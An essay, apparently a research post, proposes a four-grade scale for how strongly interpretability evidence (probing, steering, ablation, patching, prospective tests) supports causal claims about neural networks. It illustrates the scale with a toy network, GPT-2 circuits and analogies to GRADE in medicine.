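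Their own survey shows how hard it can be to match a claim's wording to its method. A language model, with some human checks, rated 53.5% of claims as worded more strongly than their method supported. When seven models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper's rules also conflict, because the survey's codebook places "encodes" on the highest level while the checklist treats it as a claim of association. The claim "the model encodes tense" in a probing paper is therefore two levels too strong under the codebook but acceptable under the checklist.

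The ladder is also too coarse to catch the mistakes that matter most in a network. Units h1 and h3 both reach the second level because they pass an intervention test, but only h1 carries the signal in normal use.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask papers to disclose their assumptions instead of grading their claims by level. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured effect supports the causal claim. Patching requires at least three: the chosen components must cover every route to the output, the swap must not open a dormant route, and the output measure must capture the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not show that any of these conditions holds. Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions,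 test or stress-test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed.

Their audit of 30 papers found none with a dedicated section on such assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. A smaller audit that also searched the main text is better evidence. It found no dedicated section in ten papers, although six discussed their assumptions in part. The papers were hand-picked, so neither audit shows how common the problem is.

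Disclosing an assumption takes little effort and helps readers see what to check, but the assumption may still be false. A researcher who patched along (h2 + h3)/√2, the misleading direction in the toy network, could openly assume that no dormant route exists and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The website Mechanistic Validity does grade individual claims. Its page *Verdicts* sets out five tiers:

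- **Proposed:** the claim is precise enough to fail, and somebody has measured something relevant.
- **Causally suggestive:** removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size.
- **Mechanistically supported:** the component is also sufficient and specific, and the result is consistent.
- **Triangulated:** methods with different assumptions agree.
- **Validated:** within a stated scope, researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction.

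The weakest type of evidence sets a claim's tier, so an unreliable measurement keeps the claim in the lowest tier however strong the other evidence is. There are two further verdicts, one for claims that the evidence contradicts and one for claims that it cannot distinguish from a rival explanation. For example, a circuit that completes code documentation might track which variable is which, or might just copy from a fixed position. Patching results fit both explanations, and *Verdicts* reports that nobody has run the prompts that would distinguish them.

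The companion page *Verdict Tier 2* says that most published findings belong in the second tier, but gives no count. Its reporting list is more useful and covers the ablation method, the effect with a confidence interval, the same figure for random components, the intact model's score, and whether anyone has tested sufficiency or specificity.

The highest of these tiers conflates the quality of the evidence with the completeness of the explanation. A narrow claim, such as that one attention head copies names, could have excellent evidence and never reach that tier because the rest of the circuit remains unexplained.

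In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade methods rather than claims, using five tiers. The first four cover whether a method is accurate and relevant to its task, whether independent experts can check its output, whether that output is stable and clear, and whether the method works on many datasets. The fifth requires the method's findings to lead to successful new experiments.

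Sanchez and Yu's best example is iterative random forests, a method that finds combinations of genes that predict a trait. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of its five findings about a heart muscle disease. Few interpretability methods have a record like this, although with only five findings, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 28% to 99%. Sanchez and Yu also count a fruit-fly study in which 16 of 20 predicted interactions matched published experiments. This evidence is weaker because the study was not a prospective test. Yu helped develop all four methods that the paper rates.

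Another of the four methods is to propose what a brain region responds to, write stories to trigger that region, and scan people as they take in the stories. Sanchez and Yu rate it robust on the top tier but only partial on the four tiers below. A method can therefore make correct predictions without being strong on the lower tiers, which are supposed to come first.

### The four grades

The following scale combines Joshi and colleagues' link between wording and evidence, the matched control from *Verdicts* and the top grade from Sanchez and Yu. X stands for a component or direction and B for a behaviour.

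| Grade | Test passed | Required controls | Permitted wording | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X predicts B better than controls do | Held-out data, an untrained copy of the network, and data that keep the likeliest correlate fixed | "B can be read from X" | The network does not use X |
| 2 | Steering or ablating X changes B more than a matched control does | An edit of equal size built the same way from scrambled labels, and several strengths or replacement values | "Changing X in this way changes B on these prompts" | The edit opens an unused route or does general damage |
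| 3 | Patching X with natural values changes B as predicted, and X is necessary and specific | Swapping and removing the whole component that contains X, checks for backups, and comparison behaviours | "The network uses X for B on inputs like these" | The inputs differ in more than one respect, or the "whole" is too broad |
| 4 | A claim at grade 3 also passes a prospective test | A dated prediction about a new intervention, on which rival explanations disagree | "The network uses X for B, and this predicted the effect of a new intervention" | The prediction was too easy, or the model has since changed |

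A claim without the controls for grade 1 has no grade. Grade 2 does not require grade 1, because h3 can steer the output without predicting anything. Grade 3 includes grade 2, and grade 4 includes grade 3.

No grade justifies the phrase "the mechanism", which implies that there is only one. Even a tiny network can contain dozens of circuits that each do its task perfectly, and ruling out the alternatives takes separate work.

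The matched control sometimes adds little. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar exception for harms that almost never occur without the treatment. A study of colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 of every 1,000 patients, and it needed no control group because bowels rarely perforate by themselves. Similarly, if steering makes a model answer English questions in fluent Welsh, a random perturbation is unlikely to have the same effect. The control matters more for refusal, because many kinds of disturbance could make a model refuse.

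Researchers should report replication beside the grade, for example as "grade 2, repeated on new prompts and with a second ablation method, in one model". A single combined number would hide whether a claim is weakly tested or just new. But a claim that holds under some defensible analysis choices and fails under others should drop one grade, much as GRADE downgrades evidence for conflicting results. Mahale's lowest threshold, agreement across 80% of settings, is a reasonable starting point for deciding when to apply the drop, though no data support 80% over 70% or 90%. Researchers can often avoid the drop by stating the analysis choice in the claim, as in "with mean ablation, removing these heads halves the score".

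The grade also does not determine what anyone should do, which is why GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Only observational studies link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness in children, but doctors can still strongly recommend paracetamol instead for a child with chickenpox because it relieves pain about as well. Similarly, a developer might sensibly run a monitor based on grade 1 evidence if false alarms do little harm, yet refuse to delete a component on grade 3 evidence if the deletion would be hard to undo.

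### Testing the order of the grades

This order rests on argument because there is no record of outcomes to check it against. But the correct answers are known for the toy network, which has units h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = 0 and output y = h1 + 2·h3.

| Candidate | Predicts x | Steering or ablation changes y | Passes tests of the whole component | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
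| h2 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| h3 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| (h2 + h3)/√2 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

The unit that carries the signal, h1, gets the highest grade, but only because the scale accepts either steering or ablation at grade 2. Pushing h1 by 1 changes y by 1. A push of the same length in a random direction changes y by about 1.12 on average, because most random directions include some of h3. If the scale accepted only steering, h1 would fail its matched control. Ablation gives the right answer because h1 is the only unit whose removal changes the output.

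Ablation does worse than steering in the version of the network with the backup unit h4, because h4 compensates for the removal of h1, while pushing h1 by 0.5 still moves the output. Steering tests whether changing the component can change the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour survives without it. Neither is the harder test, so they should get the same grade.

Passing both tests is still not enough for grade 3. The direction (h2 + h3)/√2 predicts x, steers the output, and flips it when patched. It even looks necessary. When x = +1, erasing the direction changes (h2, h3) from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which gives

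y = 1 + 2·(−0.5) = 0

When x = −1, the output is also 0. Removing h1 has the same effect, so a researcher could not use ablation to distinguish the misleading direction from the real route. They would find the mistake only by swapping or removing h2 and h3 in full.

Grade 3 therefore requires tests of the whole component. "Natural values" also has a strict meaning in grade 3, because patching the direction gives h3 a value it never has on a real input.

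These tests can still pass a false claim or hold back a true one. The misleading direction passes if the "whole" is too broad, and a true claim can stay at grade 2 if two real signals cancel. The second error seems more acceptable, since a better experiment can still raise the claim's grade.

Grade 4 has a different problem, which is that a tool can be useful even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. OTS964 slows cancer by acting on a protein its developers were not targeting. Similarly, a monitor that reads h2 will predict y perfectly. That may reasonably be all its users want, but it would not show that h2 produces y.

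For a causal claim, the prediction must therefore concern an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose one researcher thinks h1 carries the signal and another thinks h2 and h3 carry it. Before the test, each writes down what will happen to the output when the full values of h2 and h3 from the x = +1 run are copied into the x = −1 run. The first predicts no change and the second predicts a flip, so the result can support only one of them.

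### Why passing more tests may add little

Hill gives an example of an error that repeating a study does not remove. Researchers ask patients having surgery for a stomach ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare them with patients having a hernia repaired. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation, but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more recent crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and a repeat of the survey will have the same error. Hill put much more weight on similar results "reached in quite different ways".

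The likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true, makes the point exact. In an invented example, a network really uses 100 of 1,000 candidate directions. Steering works for 80% of the real ones and 20% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Patching along a direction has the same two rates. It is tempting to multiply the ratios and get 16, but the correct calculation is

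combined ratio = (ratio for steering) × P(passes patching | real, passed steering) / P(passes patching | not real, passed steering)

The second factor is 4 only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. It is 1 if both tests work through the same dormant routes and pass exactly the same directions.

| Tests passed | Real directions | Others | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
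| Steering | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Steering and patching, unrelated errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Steering and patching, shared errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Steering and a swap of the whole component | 64 | 9 | 88% |

In the last row, the swap passes 80% of the real directions but only 5% of the false ones that passed steering, so it adds much more evidence than a second test with the same weakness as steering. Nobody has measured these rates for real interpretability methods, so we can't calculate a combined ratio yet. Until someone measures them, the grade should depend on the strongest kind of test a claim has passed and should not rise with the number of tests that agree.

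### A labelled feature

*Verdicts* illustrates the lowest tier with a claim about a sparse autoencoder feature from GPT-2 Small. The feature's direction closely resembles one that a probe found for nouns. The feature is most active on nouns, and its strength correlates with the model's confidence on tasks that involve syntax.

All of this evidence is associational, so the first check is whether the association is stronger than in controls. *Verdicts* mentions no controls. The feature could be responding to particular words, or to common ones, since some words are nearly always nouns. Features from networks with random weights can also get good labels by responding to a single word. The feature's resemblance to the probe's direction adds little, because both come from the same activations and could reflect the same correlate.

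The claim so far has no grade. A researcher could test it on words that are sometimes nouns and sometimes verbs, such as "walk" in "a long walk" and "they walk home". The word is the same in both phrases, so only its role can explain a difference. If the feature separates the two uses, and features from an untrained copy of the network do so less well, the claim reaches grade 1. The researcher may then say that the feature predicts whether a word is a noun.

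Grade 2 would need an intervention. The researcher could remove the feature and check whether the model gets worse at continuing text after nouns, then remove an equally active feature with an unrelated label as a comparison. Even after that, it would be premature to call the original feature "the noun feature".

### The indirect object circuit

Researchers have studied few circuits more closely than the one that lets GPT-2 Small pick "Mary" over "John", and its grade depends on the exact claim. One modest claim is that the circuit's attention heads help the model choose the right name. *Verdicts* places the circuit in its second tier, which requires that removing the heads does more harm than removing a random set of the same size. *Verdict Tier 2* illustrates this with an effect of 0.73 for 26 circuit heads against 0.12 for random ones, but names no source for those figures. If the comparison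 holds, this claim has grade 2.

Some of the evidence for grade 3 also exists. Path patching gives heads the values they take on real sentences, and the model's answers change as the proposed algorithm predicts. Necessity is harder to show, because backup heads make up for most of the loss when researchers remove the main name movers. A fair test has to either remove the backups as well or give the heads values taken from an altered sentence.

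Specificity has not been shown. The same heads may copy words in many other tasks, and *Verdict Tier 2* lists the comparison with general language tasks as an open question. The modest claim stays at grade 2. It has held up on new prompts, and Pythia models use a broadly similar algorithm, although one group of heads has the opposite effect in those models.

The stronger claim is that this set of heads is enough to perform the task. It also starts at grade 2, based on the original finding that the heads keep 87% of the logit difference when everything else is mean-ablated. According to *Verdicts*, that figure drops below 50% with resample ablation. Mahale's conflicting analyses of the same task are another reason for caution. A claim drops to grade 1 if it reverses when the ablation method changes. The narrower claim that the heads keep 87% *under mean ablation* can stay at grade 2, as long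 as random sets of the same number of heads keep much less.

### The modular addition network

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues explained a one-layer network that does modular addition, the kind of sum people do with clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The network treats numbers as angles. With a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. A standard identity then adds two angles by multiplying:

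cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, the right answer to 9 + 5 scores 1, and the wrong answer 3 scores almost as high, at 0.87. With k = 5, the right answer still scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 3, so a network that combines several frequencies can separate the answers clearly.

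*Verdicts* puts this account in its highest tier, reporting that the algorithm explains every weight matrix and that the account has passed tests of necessity, sufficiency, specificity and quantitative predictions. This evidence would satisfy grade 3, with one adjustment to the specificity requirement. Specificity normally means that an edit harms the claimed behaviour more than it harms others, but this network has no other behaviours. That leaves only the matched control, and the obvious choice is to remove frequencies that the algorithm does not use.

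Grade 4 requires a prediction that someone made before seeing the data. The highest tier in *Verdicts* has a similar requirement, but the page does not identify the qualifying prediction or its date. Grade 3 is the safer verdict until someone points to a dated prediction. Researchers could easily make a new one, for instance by forecasting which sums the network will get wrong after it loses one frequency.

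The grade covers one small network and one kind of sum. Different random starting weights can lead to different circuits, so a network from a second training run would need its own test. A high-grade claim about a toy network is not necessarily more useful than a grade 2 claim about a model that people rely on.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug trials need random assignment because nobody can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. Interpretability researchers can rerun a prompt with one exact edit as often as they like, with very little compute. Nearly every steering, ablation and patching experiment would therefore start at high certainty under GRADE. The uncertainty in these experiments is mostly about how to interpret the edit, since an exact intervention can put the network into a state it never enters by itself. The scale therefore sorts interventions by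 how closely they match normal use, which is rarely an issue in drug trials.

Interpretability researchers also have far more candidates to search than geneticists do. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and geneticists can adjust their statistics for the number they test. A layer of 768 activations contains infinitely many directions, and a search can keep adjusting a direction until it produces the effect the researcher wants. There is no simple correction for this, and the nearest substitute is to rerun the whole search on scrambled labels or an untrained network, which is why those controls appear so early in the scale.

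A drug target also stays the same for decades. The gene PCSK9 does the same job in today's patients as in the people whose mutations first drew attention to it, whereas developers replace their models every few months. The closest medical parallel is an infection that evolves. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes antibody treatments that reduced deaths from COVID-19 in randomised trials in 2020 and 2021. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the protein that the antibodies bind, and in laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The quality of the trials had not changed, but they had become very indirect evidence about current patients, and the guideline panel recommended strongly against the drugs.

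*Core GRADE 5* advises against marking evidence down for most differences between patients, such as age, because the relative effect of a treatment seldom depends on them. Interpretability researchers have no comparable experience with differences between models. The indirect object heads that reverse their effect in Pythia suggest that it is safer to assume a grade applies only to the model version tested, until someone repeats the test on the next one.

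A team with its prompts and controls ready could retest a claim on the day a new model appears. But the test requires access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the most widely used models seldom give to outsiders. Those companies would therefore have to do most of the retesting needed to keep grades for their models up to date.
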